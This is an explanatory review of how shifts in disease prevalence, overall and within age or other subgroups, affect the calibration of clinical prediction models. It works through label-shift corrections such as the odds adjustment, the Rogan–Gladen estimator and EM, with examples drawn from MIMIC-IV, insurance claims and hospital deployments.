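# Correcting clinical prediction models when disease prevalence shifts within patient subgroups

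## Clinical prediction models and the meaning of a prevalence shift

A clinical prediction model is a formula or algorithm that estimates the probability that a patient has a disease, or will develop one, from information such as age, symptoms and test results. The *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024), a guideline for reporting such models, calls them diagnostic if they estimate present disease and prognostic if they estimate future disease. Its examples include the Framingham score for cardiovascular disease and FRAX for fractures caused by osteoporosis. Models range from regression equations with a few terms to neural networks. Doctors use them to decide which patients to test further, monitor or treat. Researchers publish thousands of new models a year, and in the first twelve months of the covid-19 pandemic they produced at least 731 studies of models for that disease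 alone.

Developers fit a model to one group of patients, and doctors then apply it to another. If the disease is rarer or more common in the second group, the model's probabilities can be wrong even if the disease looks exactly the same in both groups.

### What a health record supplies, and when

Clinical prediction models are often built from electronic health records, which hold what hospital staff have measured, ordered, written and billed for each patient. MIMIC-IV, a public research database of such records, covers adults admitted to the emergency department or intensive care at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center between 2008 and 2019. The tutorial *Generating Synthetic Electronic Health Record Data Using Generative Adversarial Networks* lists the database's contents: diagnoses, procedures, treatments, measurements, orders, free-text notes and a marker of death within a year of the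 last stay.

The file also contains the diagnosis, but it is recorded late. *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage* (Ramadan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) explains that hospital staff enter diagnostic billing codes after the clinical event, can revise them during the stay, and finalise them only after discharge. MIMIC keeps only the final codes, so developers cannot see the delay in a completed file. To show the risk, Ramadan and colleagues trained three models to predict death in hospital using only codes from the same admission. The models separated patients who died from those who survived almost perfectly, helped by codes such as "brain death" that no doctor would have had in time to act on. Of 92 published studies that predicted an outcome within the same admission, 37 used such codes as inputs.

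A hospital that trains a model on last year's admissions knows those patients' diagnoses, but a hospital that wants to use the model on this morning's admissions does not know theirs. The source population is the patients with known diagnoses on whom developers train the model, and the target population is the patients on whom doctors use it. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, describe true diagnoses after deployment as often delayed, costly or entirely unavailable.

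Even in the source data, diagnoses may be missing or inaccurate. Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, study selective labels, where a hospital learns the outcome only for patients someone chose to test. Other records contain a stand-in for the diagnosis, such as a billing code. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) warns that when access to care or testing habits influence the stand-in, a model can predict it accurately and still learn a distorted picture of the disease. If doctors order the decisive test more readily for old patients than for young ones, and the developer counts everyone untested as healthy, the estimated source prevalence among the young is too low even before any shift. The standard corrections assume that the source diagnoses are correct, so they inherit this kind of error.

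### Notation

Teisseyre and Mielniczuk (2025), in *A generalized approach to label shift*, split each patient's record into the diagnosis y, the variable z that defines the subgroups (such as age or sex), and the remaining features x. A patient with the disease has y = 1, and a patient without it has y = 0. Probabilities are written as p in the source and q in the target. The source data include x, z and y for every patient, but the target data include only x and z.

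Prevalence, the share of patients who have the disease, is p(y = 1) in the source and q(y = 1) in the target. Within a subgroup it is p(y = 1 | z) or q(y = 1 | z), where the vertical bar means "given". A prediction model estimates the posterior, p(y = 1 | x, z), which is the probability that a patient has the disease given everything recorded about them. When subgroups are not involved, x can stand for all the features.

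### Measures of performance

*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) applies the usual performance measures to one model, ADNEX, which estimates before surgery how likely an ovarian tumour is to be malignant. Its developers used data from 5,909 patients recruited between 1999 and 2012. The test data came from 894 women recruited between 2015 and 2019, of whom 434 had a malignant tumour, a prevalence of 49%.

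Doctors set a threshold to turn a probability into a decision. A common choice for ADNEX is 10%, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each one that a patient needed. At this threshold the model flagged 578 women. They included 414 of the 434 women with malignant tumours, so the model's sensitivity, the share of sick patients it flags, was 0.95. The model also flagged 164 of the 460 women with benign tumours, a false positive rate of 0.36. Its specificity, the share of healthy patients it leaves unflagged, was therefore 0.64.

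Sensitivity and the false positive rate are conditional on the diagnosis, but a doctor seeing a new patient knows whether the model flagged the patient, not the diagnosis. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who are sick, here 414 out of 578, or 0.72. The negative predictive value is the share of unflagged patients who are healthy, here 0.94.

Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity. For ADNEX it is 0.80. It gives the sick and the healthy equal weight regardless of their numbers, so a model cannot score well on a rare disease by calling everyone healthy. Teisseyre and Mielniczuk use it to judge their correction. But Van Calster and colleagues object that missing a cancer and alarming a healthy woman are almost never equally bad. They also show that unless the threshold equals the prevalence, a model with correct probabilities can score lower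 than one with incorrect probabilities. A gain in balanced accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the predicted risks have become more accurate.

Discrimination is a model's ability to rank sick patients above healthy ones. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen sick patient gets a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen healthy one. A model that cannot tell them apart scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. ADNEX scored 0.91. The AUC depends only on the order of the predicted risks, so dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave it at 0.91, although even a woman at extremely high risk would then fall below the threshold.

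Checking calibration, the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies, would immediately reveal that mistake. ADNEX had a much smaller calibration error in the test data, where there were 23% more malignant tumours than the sum of its predicted probabilities. So a model can rank patients very well and still give risks that are too low. *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), the journal version of the guidance, therefore treats a calibration plot as essential alongside the AUC. Calibration can also hold on average but fail within subgroups. Van Calster and colleagues suggest separate subgroup plots as one way to check for this, and they drew them by menopausal status for ADNEX.

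### Why prevalence matters

Bayes' rule connects the measures that start from the diagnosis with the ones that start from the flag:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + false positive rate × (1 − prevalence))

The numerator is the share of all patients who are sick and flagged, and the denominator is the share who are flagged, whether or not they are sick. As an example, a test with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9 could be given to 1,000 patients in each of three clinics.

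| Prevalence | Sick and flagged | Healthy and flagged | Positive predictive value | Negative predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 16 | 98 | 0.14 | 0.995 |
| 10% | 80 | 90 | 0.47 | 0.976 |
| 30% | 240 | 70 | 0.77 | 0.913 |

The test is the same in every row, but the share of flagged patients who are sick rises from about one in seven in the first clinic to more than three in four in the last.

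The same rule works for a single patient's posterior, and it is simplest in odds, the probability of disease divided by the probability of no disease. To get the odds after seeing the patient's features, multiply the odds before seeing them, which depend only on prevalence, by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common those features are among the sick than among the healthy. A flag from the test in the table has a likelihood ratio of 0.8 / 0.1 = 8. A model trained in the 30% clinic assigns flagged patients a risk of 0.77. In the 2% clinic, the same model still assigns them 0.77, but their real risk is 0.14.

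Differences of this size occur in practice. In *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025) pooled 53 studies and calculated the positive predictive value, in different populations, of a flag with a likelihood ratio of 10, about the best they had found. For suicide in the general population, with a yearly rate of 0.01%, the value was 0.1%. For suicide after hospital treatment for self-harm, where the rate is 2%, it was 17%, and for repeated self-harm in such patients, at 16%, it was 66%. Spittal and colleagues add that a source prevalence can be an artefact of study design. Case-control studies commonly recruit equal numbers of sick and healthy people, which gives a prevalence of 50% that may not occur in any clinic.

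An imaging competition shows the effect with the model held fixed. Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues (2026), in *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting*, compared eleven systems for spotting early cancerous change in Barrett's oesophagus, a condition of the gullet that raises the risk of cancer. On the full test set, where about one image in eight was abnormal, the best system had an AUC of 0.920 and, at a sensitivity of 90%, a positive predictive value of 0.320. When the organisers resampled the images to one abnormal for every hundred normal, the positive predictive value fell to 0.035. Bayes' rule accounts for nearly all of the fall. The original value of 0.320 implies a likelihood ratio of about 3.4, which gives a positive predictive value of 0.033 at the lower prevalence.

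Doctors are unlikely to notice the problem unaided. In *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning*, Hefter, Hinkel and Hinkel (2026) gave 30 physicians and 56 students the prevalence, sensitivity and specificity in eight problems and had them calculate the positive predictive value. Between 65% and 93% of participants got each problem wrong, and the physicians did not do significantly better than the students on a score that combined correctness with confidence. The sample was small, but the results fit decades of similar findings. A model that outputs a risk spares the doctor this calculation, but it helps only if the prevalence built into it is correct.

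### Covariate shift and label shift

Under covariate shift, the mix of patient features changes while the risk for a patient with given features stays the same, for example when clinicians apply a model trained on younger patients to an older population. Under label shift, prevalence changes while the distribution of features within both the sick and the healthy groups stays the same, for example when influenza becomes more common in winter but its symptoms do not change.

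In the notation above, covariate shift means that p(x) differs from q(x) but p(y | x) = q(y | x), so an accurate posterior stays accurate. Label shift means that p(y) differs from q(y) but p(x | y) = q(x | y), so the likelihood ratio stays the same but the posterior changes. For example, a patient with the same fever and cough is more likely to have influenza in January than in July. Because the likelihood ratio is unchanged, someone who knew the new prevalence could correct the posterior by replacing the old prevalence with the new one.

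Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare*, judge that several parts of the distribution change together more often than not in healthcare. Label shift is most plausible for features that the disease produces, such as symptoms. But patient records also include age, which disease does not cause. If prevention for the elderly lapses, the sick will be older on average than before, and the label-shift assumption will fail for age even if every symptom looks the same.

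Teisseyre and Mielniczuk give an example with two age groups of equal size. In the source, 20% of patients aged 40 or under and 40% of those over 40 have the disease. In the target, the figures are 10% and 50%. Overall prevalence is 30% in both populations, so a correction based only on overall prevalence would change nothing. If the test from the table keeps the same sensitivity and false positive rate in each group, its positive predictive value across all patients also stays at 0.77. But the probability of disease after a positive test falls from 0.67 to 0.47 in younger patients and rises from 0.84 to 0.89 in older ones. Checking average calibration would hardly reveal the change either. A model that combined the test result with age and was perfectly calibrated in the source would correctly predict an average risk of 0.30 in the target, but its average prediction for the younger group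 would be 0.16, when the true prevalence is 0.10.

If prevalence changed differently in old and young patients, the obvious remedy is to estimate the new prevalence separately for each age group. This requires estimating two prevalences instead of one from patients whose diagnoses are unknown, with fewer patients for each estimate. It also still assumes that, among patients of the same age and diagnosis, symptoms are distributed the same way in the source and target populations. Whether estimating prevalence by age makes the correction trustworthy is therefore an open question.

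## How prediction models degrade in health records

If only prevalence changes, a model's predicted risks become wrong, but it still ranks patients as well as before. Health records rarely change in only one way, though, and many studies of ageing models mainly measure ranking, so they may miss the errors that a change in prevalence causes.

### What a prevalence change damages

Under label shift, the distribution of a model's scores stays the same among patients with the disease and among those without it. Van Amsterdam (2024) proves in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* that the AUC, and the sensitivity and specificity at every cut-off, then do not change.

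Calibration does not survive. If the model was calibrated in the source, Bayes' rule gives

log odds of the real risk = log odds of the predicted risk + (log odds of the target prevalence − log odds of the source prevalence)

The term in brackets is the same for every patient, so a calibration curve drawn in log odds moves up or down without tilting. The error in predicted probability, however, varies between patients, as the table shows for a model trained at a prevalence of 30%.

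| Predicted risk | Real risk if prevalence falls to 10% | Real risk if prevalence rises to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3% | 21% |
| 30% | 10% | 50% |
| 50% | 21% | 70% |
| 90% | 70% | 95% |

The best cut-off also changes with prevalence. Suppose doctors want to treat everyone whose real risk is at least 10%. Where prevalence has fallen to 10%, the cut-off should rise to a predicted risk of 30%. Doctors who keep the old cut-off of 10% will treat people whose real risk is as low as 3%. Where prevalence has risen to 50%, the cut-off should drop to about 5%. Correcting the cut-off raises either sensitivity or specificity and lowers the other.

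A cut-off chosen to reach a given predictive value depends even more directly on prevalence. In *ARMD-Predict*, Nateghi Haredasht, Marshall and colleagues (2026) used 7.5 million laboratory results from four US medical centres to predict whether an antibiotic would work against a patient's infection. They looked for a score above which 95% of infections would respond. Six of their 23 models had no such score. For three others, more than 95% of all infections responded, so flagging every patient would meet the target without the model.

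In the same project, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues resampled their data so that 40% of infections were resistant. The median gap between predicted and observed resistance rates was then 0.20, or 20 percentage points, and replacing the old prevalence with the correct one cut it to 0.06. The resampling left the scores within the resistant and susceptible groups unchanged, so it produced label shift by design. The correction helped less with real differences between hospitals. The team also trained models on three centres and tested them on the fourth, and in five of 20 comparisons the resistance rate differed from the training rate by at least three percentage points. The mean gap in those five was 0.061, and using the correct prevalence reduced it only to 0.037, leaving about three fifths of the error.

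A smaller example comes from Kawasaki disease, a childhood inflammation of the blood vessels. *Development and validation of an interpretable machine learning model* describes a model that predicts dangerous widening of the coronary arteries, which affected 2.4% of patients in a Suzhou cohort and 9.7% in a Fuzhou cohort. The developers attributed the model's miscalibration to this difference and re-estimated only the intercept, the constant that shifts every patient's log odds by the same amount. If the cohorts differed only in prevalence, a child with a predicted risk of 5% at the Suzhou rate would have a risk of 19% at the Fuzhou rate.

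The area under the precision-recall curve, a popular measure, can make a model appear to have improved when the disease has only become more common. The curve plots positive predictive value against sensitivity. The area under it equals the prevalence for a model that ranks patients at random, and it tends to rise with prevalence. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues, 2024) followed a delirium model at a German community hospital. Between 2019 and 2020, the area under the model's precision-recall curve rose from 0.35 to 0.51, which looks like a large improvement. But the AUC barely changed, from 0.969 to 0.972, while the recorded rate of delirium rose from 1.9% to 3.2%.

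### What a fall in AUC suggests

If the AUC falls by more than chance would explain, something other than prevalence has changed, though prevalence may have changed too. For example, the patients may have become more alike. In Van Amsterdam's example, a model that predicts heart attacks and strokes from age and diabetes is developed in general practice and then used in a diabetes clinic. Every patient in the clinic has diabetes, so diabetes no longer helps the model distinguish higher-risk patients from lower-risk ones. The AUC may well fall, but each predicted risk can still be correct. This is covariate shift, and raising or lowering everyone's predicted risk would only make the predictions less accurate.

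A more worrying explanation is that the features no longer carry the same information about the disease, because doctors have changed how they treat it or clerks have changed how they record it. Training a new model on the later patients can help distinguish the two explanations. If the new model ranks these patients no better than the old one, they have become harder to rank. If it ranks them clearly better, the old model relies on relationships that have changed.

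Van Amsterdam expects a change in patient population to affect diagnostic and prognostic models differently. A diagnostic model mostly predicts a disease from the symptoms it causes, so a different population is likely to mean a different prevalence, which does not change the AUC. A prognostic model predicts an outcome from its causes, such as age and cholesterol, so a different population means a different mix of features, which changes the AUC but not the calibration. To test this, van Amsterdam took 1,170 later validations from an existing review of cardiovascular models and compared the AUC in each with the model's original AUC. The relative change in AUC varied about eight times as much among prognostic models as among diagnostic ones (95% confidence interval 3.4 to 15.1).

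The result is consistent with the theory, but only 16 of the 1,170 validations concerned diagnostic models, and the review had no usable figures on calibration, so it could not test the half of the theory that concerns calibration. Van Amsterdam concedes that many diagnostic models include age and other risk factors that the disease does not cause. Reviews of diagnostic tests do find that sensitivity and specificity vary with prevalence, which doctors call the spectrum effect. A hospital with more cases may also have cases that are more advanced, which are easier to detect.

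A falling AUC suggests that more than prevalence has changed, but a stable AUC is weaker evidence that nothing else has. At the German community hospital, the sepsis model raised alerts for 11.9% of patients in 2018 and 17.2% in 2021. Recorded sepsis was 1.7% in both years, and the AUC hardly moved (0.963 and 0.956). With so few cases, nearly all the extra alerts must have been for patients without sepsis, so specificity fell, which a change in prevalence alone cannot cause. Cabanillas Silva and colleagues suspect that patient records had grown longer, giving the model more data that could trigger an alert.

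A model can also degrade while its AUC rises. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* (2026) describes a model trained on emergency visits from 2016 and 2017 to predict which patients would need a bed. Over the following six years, its AUC was 0.875, up from 0.860 in training, but its average daily error in the number of beds grew from 0.04 to 7.42. This pattern resembles the effect of a change in prevalence. However, a version retrained every quarter reached an AUC of 0.892, so the relationship between the features and admission had probably changed as well.

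### Why prevalence differs between hospitals and years

Some differences are real differences in disease. Jaspers and colleagues mention season and patient selection as causes. For example, a cardiac centre sees more heart attacks among its patients with chest pain than a general practitioner does, because general practitioners refer suspicious cases to it.

Other differences come from how disease is defined and recorded. The current definition of sepsis, Sepsis-3, dates from 2016, and criteria for children followed only in 2024. *Machine Learning on the Pediatric Intensive Care (PIC) Database*, a review of models built on Chinese hospital data from 2010 to 2018, warns that the studies applied different definitions, so their results are hard to compare. Doctors can also get better at noticing a disease. At the second hospital that Cabanillas Silva and colleagues studied, a German heart and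 diabetes centre, recorded delirium increased while staff made extensive efforts to recognise and treat it. The researchers discarded data from the earlier years because they suspected that many cases had gone unrecorded.

The recorded prevalence of a disease can fall while treatment for it rises. Ji, Alaa and Sontag (2023), in *Large-Scale Study of Temporal Shift in Health Insurance Claims*, found that in 2020 American patients made fewer claims for diabetes, high blood pressure and high cholesterol, but that prescriptions for the main drugs against them rose. Patients were avoiding routine appointments during the pandemic, so doctors had fewer chances to record these diagnoses.

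Only some of these causes are likely to produce label shift. A winter wave of influenza may well do so, but better recognition of delirium probably adds milder cases, so the typical patient with a delirium code changes too. A referral policy changes the kinds of patients who arrive, both sick and healthy.

### Sepsis and death at one Boston hospital

Guo, Pfohl and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness*, used MIMIC-IV to test how a model performs if a hospital never updates it. They trained neural networks on patients admitted to intensive care in 2008–2010 and applied them to patients from 2017–2019. Four hours after admission, the networks predicted death, a long stay, the need for a ventilator, and sepsis. Predictions worsened most for sepsis, where the old networks' AUC on the later patients was 0.090 lower than that of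 networks trained on patients from 2017–2019.

Guo and colleagues considered 100 hypothetical patients, 11 of whom would develop sepsis, and a risk cut-off of 10%. With its 2008–2010 sensitivity and specificity, the model would miss four cases and raise 25 false alarms. With its 2017–2019 values, it would miss five cases and raise 32 false alarms.

Prevalence fell from 12.7% to 10.6%, but this explains little of the model's decline in performance. Sensitivity fell from 0.65 to 0.57 and specificity from 0.72 to 0.64, and a change in prevalence alone would have affected neither. By Bayes' rule, the drop in prevalence alone would have lowered the positive predictive value from 0.25 to 0.22. The changes in sensitivity and specificity lowered it further, to 0.16. A uniform increase in the later patients' scores would not explain these changes either, because it would have raised sensitivity while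 lowering specificity.

Case mix alone is an unlikely explanation, because the newer networks ranked the same patients better. A change of definition is also unlikely, since Guo and colleagues applied Sepsis-3 to every year. The remaining explanations are changes in care and in recording, which cannot be separated with this study design. Guo and colleagues did not investigate the cause, but they tested several methods meant to make models robust. Some of these used data from up to 1,500 later patients, without their diagnoses, to make the network represent the two periods similarly. None did substantially better than ordinary training on all the data from 2008 to 2016. Guo and colleagues take this as a sign that it is hard to repair a model without knowing what kind of shift has occurred.

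In 2015, American hospitals replaced the ninth version of the International Classification of Diseases (ICD-9), which has about 13,000 codes, with the tenth, which has about 68,000. Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts as an Early Indicator*, looked for the effects of this change in 239,246 MIMIC-IV admissions. They trained a separate model to predict death in hospital for each year from 2008 to 2019 and tested each model on all twelve years. They also measured how much the patients' features differed from year to year, which can be done without knowing who died. In both analyses, the years fell into an earlier and a later group, with the break around the change of codes. Models generally did best on years in the same group as their training year.

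Fernández-Narro and colleagues conclude that overall prevalence did not shift, because the share of patients who died was stable. This is the clearest case of a model degrading because of a change in coding rather than prevalence. But a stable total could hide opposite changes in young and old patients. The models also relied heavily on codes from the same admission, which made them unusually vulnerable to a coding change.

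The statistical link between the unlabelled measure and performance is weaker than it looks. Fernández-Narro and colleagues report p-values of 0.02 to 0.03 for almost every comparison, but the data cover only twelve years. If two quantities each split those years into two consecutive blocks near the middle, and the splits are a year apart, the test gives a p-value of about 0.015 whatever caused the splits. Any other change at the hospital around 2014 would have fitted as well. The dates in MIMIC-IV are also uncertain by up to a year, although the main conclusions held when the team used the original three-year groups. The study supports checking for new codes before trusting an old model, but it does not show that unlabelled data can be used to predict how much performance will fall, or for which patients.

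Zhou, Chen and Lipton (2023), in *Evaluating Model Performance in Medical Datasets Over Time*, also predicted deaths in MIMIC-IV, but among intensive care patients, and found that the AUC stayed fairly stable. This may be partly because their yearly results, like those of Fernández-Narro and colleagues, rest on approximate dates, which smooth out sudden changes. Performance changed much more abruptly in their tests on American cancer registries. In 1988 the registries introduced a new scheme for coding how far lung cancer had spread, and newly trained models suddenly predicted five-year survival better. When the registries dropped those codes after 2003, models that relied on them deteriorated sharply. Models whose training data included years before 1988 avoided the drop, presumably because they had also learned to predict survival without the codes.

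### Shifts across 242 outcomes in insurance claims

Data from a single hospital cannot show how common such problems are, so Ji and colleagues scanned the claims of more than 1.6 million people, mostly in Pennsylvania and New Jersey, for 242 outcomes: 100 new diagnoses, 100 abnormal laboratory results and 42 groups of procedures. Tracking these outcomes from 2015 to 2020 gave 1,010 prediction tasks. For each task, they trained one model on the previous year's data and another on the current year's, then compared both on current patients. They counted a shift if the newer model's AUC was higher by more than 0.01 and the difference was statistically significant.

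By this standard, 98 tasks (9.7%) had shifted for the population as a whole, 62 of them in 2020. The 9.7% figure understates the effect of prevalence changes. If an old model and a new one differ only in the prevalence built into them, they rank patients identically, so the scan would miss the shifts that label-shift corrections can repair.

It also means that the shifts it did find involved more than prevalence. For example, the frequency of colonoscopies fell from 1.2% to 0.8% in 2020. Ji and colleagues call this label shift, their term for any change in how often an outcome occurs. But the newer model ranked patients much better than the old one, so the people who still had colonoscopies must have differed from those who had them before. The old model's AUC was higher in 2020 than in 2019, so someone who tracked only that figure would have seen no problem.

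Between 2017 and 2018, many laboratories switched to a new formula for calculating a blood measure of kidney function and filed the result under a new name. For a model that predicted low values under the old name, the outcome became much rarer, even though patients' kidney function had not changed. Ji and colleagues merged the six versions of the measure into one. The frequency of low values then stayed between 2.5% and 3.1%, and the old and new models both reached an AUC of about 0.91. A label-shift correction would have adjusted for the renaming as if disease prevalence had changed.

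Other cases look like changes in care, and they affected some patients far more than others. The share of people who received a specialist consultation in hospital fell by a third in 2019, from 0.52% to 0.35%, but among those with heart failure it fell by three quarters, from 7.5% to 1.8%. A single correction for everyone would have left the predicted risks for heart failure patients much too high. Ji and colleagues show that, under certain assumptions, one could instead multiply each prediction by the ratio of new to old prevalence among patients who share a few chosen features. They add that features that satisfy those assumptions are unlikely to exist in healthcare.

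In 93.0% of tasks, Ji and colleagues found at least one subpopulation in which the newer model did better. An algorithm searched for patients on whom the old model did worse, and it could use the outcome itself to define them. A subpopulation might consist of people aged 45 to 50 who later turn out to have cancer, whom no doctor could identify in advance. The figure does show that average performance can hide worse results for some patients. However, it is not the share of tasks with a problem in some age group, and it provides little evidence of how often prevalence shifts differently by age.

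### Deployed models and age groups

Newer work confirms that calibration tends to fail before ranking does. *Validation is not enough* (2026) reports that calibration deteriorated earlier and further than the AUC in several clinical AI systems after deployment. A change in prevalence could produce this pattern, but the deterioration was more closely associated with missing inputs and late data than with changes in prevalence or demographics. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (2025), which studied a model used by the US Veterans Health Administration, names patient characteristics and outcome prevalence as the two primary causes of such deterioration. Both papers can be right about the systems they studied, and an association with missing data does not prove that missing data caused the deterioration.

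At the German community hospital, calibration drifted for sepsis and delirium but not for acute kidney injury. Cabanillas Silva and colleagues suspect this is because sepsis and delirium were identified from billing codes, and kidney injury from laboratory values. They also made kidney injury artificially rarer to see whether low numbers explained the difference, and still found no drift. However, they lowered its rate in both the calibration data and the test data, so the experiment tested the effect of rarity, not of a change in prevalence. The jump in recorded delirium could by itself have made the predicted odds too low by a factor of 1.7. The researchers found no loss of clinical usefulness. Most of them worked for Dedalus HealthCare, the company behind the models.

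With diagnoses from both hospitals, researchers can look for the patients who are worst affected. In *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025) moved a model for predicting unplanned readmission from an academic hospital to one that serves poorer patients. Accuracy fell by 6.1% on average, but by 15.4% in a subgroup that made up 42% of the new patients. Their method separates changes in the mix of features from changes in risk given those features, and it implicated the number of earlier emergency visits in both. The two hospitals had extracted this number differently, and once the researchers corrected it, the loss from the changed mix was no longer significant. The method alone cannot single out prevalence, because a pure prevalence change also alters the risk for patients with given features.

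The most relevant evidence for a correction by age is calibration in each age group before and after deployment, but such evidence is very scarce. When prevalence shifts by different amounts across groups, their calibration errors also differ, which *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) treats as a fairness problem. Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues had millions of results but compared age groups only by AUC, which cannot reveal a prevalence change within a group.

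*Predicting clinical outcomes in Helicobacter pylori-positive patients using supervised learning* reports calibration in three age bands for models that identify stomach cancer, but only for 273 patients during development, not after deployment. Only 59 of them were 65 or older, and 28 of those had cancer. With so few patients, even the cancer rate in that band has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, which is too wide to detect most of the prevalence changes described above.

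## Label shift and the standard corrections

Label shift requires the joint distribution of all the features to stay the same among the sick and among the healthy, p(x | y) = q(x | y). The assumption would fail if fever and cough were each as common among influenza patients as before but now occurred together more often.

*A Semiparametric Efficient Approach To Label Shift Estimation and Quantification* (Chow, 2022) gives a simple case in which the label shift assumption should hold. A disease may be more common in one region than another, but sick people's temperatures and heart rates should be similar in both, because geography does not change what the disease does to the body. The spectrum effect described earlier makes this argument less convincing for hospital patients.

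If label shift holds, a hospital can correct a model without retraining it by estimating the new prevalence and adjusting each predicted risk to match.

### The odds correction

The log-odds formula in the previous section is easiest to derive in ordinary odds. Bayes' rule gives

source odds = [p(x | y = 1) / p(x | y = 0)] × [p(y = 1) / p(y = 0)]

target odds = [q(x | y = 1) / q(x | y = 0)] × [q(y = 1) / q(y = 0)]

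Under label shift the likelihood ratio is the same in both lines, so it cancels when the second line is divided by the first:

target odds = source odds × (target prevalence odds / source prevalence odds)

The model's predicted risk already reflects the likelihood ratio, so there is no need to estimate the ratio separately, which would be difficult for a record with hundreds of features.

Suppose prevalence rises from 10% to 30%. The prevalence odds rise from 1/9 to 3/7, a ratio of 3.86. A patient with a predicted risk of 0.20 has odds of 0.25. Multiplying these by 3.86 gives corrected odds of 0.96, which correspond to a risk of 0.96 / 1.96, or about 0.49.

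Machine-learning papers usually write the same correction with a weight for each diagnosis, equal to its target prevalence divided by its source prevalence. Here the weight is 0.3 / 0.1 = 3 for the sick and 0.7 / 0.9 = 0.78 for the healthy. Multiplying 0.20 by 3 and 0.80 by 0.78 gives 0.60 and 0.62, and rescaling them to sum to one again gives a 0.49 probability of disease. The weighted version also works for more than two diagnoses. Developers can instead use the weights to retrain the model, but Garg, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation*, caution that this may work poorly for large neural networks.

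The correction does not remove errors the model already made in the source. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) shows that these errors stay the same size in log odds. If the model predicts 0.25 for a patient whose source risk is really 0.20, the corrected risk is 0.56 instead of 0.49, so an error of five percentage points grows to seven. A wrong estimate of the new prevalence also makes the corrected risk wrong. If the hospital believes that prevalence has risen to 20% when it has risen to 30%, a patient with a predicted risk of 0.20 gets a corrected risk of 0.36 instead of 0.49.

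### Estimating prevalence from the share of patients flagged

Estimating how many target patients are sick without a single target diagnosis sounds impossible. But the target patients are a mixture of sick and healthy people, and the source data show how the model behaves on each. Only the proportions of the mixture are unknown. If θ is the target prevalence, then

share flagged = sensitivity × θ + false positive rate × (1 − θ)

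and solving for θ gives the confusion-matrix estimator:

θ = (share flagged − false positive rate) / (sensitivity − false positive rate)

The test from the first section has a sensitivity of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.1. In the clinic with a prevalence of 2%, it flags 114 of 1,000 patients. Counting every flagged patient as sick would give a prevalence of 11.4%. The formula gives (0.114 − 0.1) / 0.7, which is 2%.

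Epidemiologists know this as the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper by Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen on estimating prevalence from a screening test. They write it as (apparent prevalence + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1), which is the same formula because the false positive rate is one minus the specificity. Vaz, Izbicki and Stern (2018), in *Quantification Under Prior Probability Shift*, credit an earlier version to Gart and Buck (1966). When there are several possible diagnoses, a confusion matrix replaces the two error rates. It shows how often patients with each diagnosis receive each prediction, and solving for the prevalences means inverting it.

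Vaz and colleagues show that any number calculated from a patient's features, such as the predicted risk, can replace the flag. With predicted risk, the prevalence estimate is the average risk in the target minus the average for healthy source patients, divided by the average for sick source patients minus the average for healthy ones. They also show that the estimator requires less than full label shift, because only the number used, whether a flag or a risk, must have the same distribution in the source and target among the sick and among the healthy. If a hospital changes how it records a feature that the model ignores, the estimate is unaffected.

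### The EM estimator

In 2002 Marco Saerens, Patrice Latinne and Christine Decaestecker proposed estimating prevalence with expectation–maximisation (EM), a general technique for data with missing values. Here the missing values are the diagnoses. *Estimating prevalence with precision and accuracy* (2025) sets out the steps for a single disease:

1. Take the source prevalence as the first guess.
2. Correct every target patient's predicted risk with the odds formula, as if the guess were right.
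3. Average the corrected risks. The average is the new guess.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the guess stops changing.

Suppose developers build a model on the same test at a source prevalence of 10%. The model gives flagged patients a risk of 0.471 and unflagged patients a risk of 0.024. In the target population, the test flags 310 of 1,000 patients. The first guess for the target prevalence is the source prevalence, so the first round of correction leaves the risks unchanged, and their average is (310 × 0.471 + 690 × 0.024) / 1,000 = 0.163.

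In the second round, the estimated prevalence is 16.3%. This gives odds of 0.194 instead of 0.111, so every patient's odds go up by a factor of 1.75. The risk rises to 0.608 for flagged patients and 0.041 for unflagged ones, and the average risk is now 0.217.

| Round | Guess | Risk if flagged | Risk if not flagged | Average risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 0.471 | 0.024 | 0.163 |
| 2 | 16.3% | 0.608 | 0.041 | 0.217 |
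| 3 | 21.7% | 0.689 | 0.058 | 0.254 |
| 4 | 25.4% | 0.731 | 0.070 | 0.275 |
| Final | 30.0% | 0.774 | 0.087 | 0.300 |

The guess rises as long as the test flags more patients than the guessed prevalence would produce. It settles at 30%, where the average corrected risk equals the guess. The confusion-matrix estimator gives the same answer, (0.31 − 0.1) / 0.7 = 0.30. The two methods agree here because the model produces only two risks. With a full range of risks, EM also uses the difference between a patient at 0.55 and one at 0.95, while the confusion-matrix estimator counts both as flagged.

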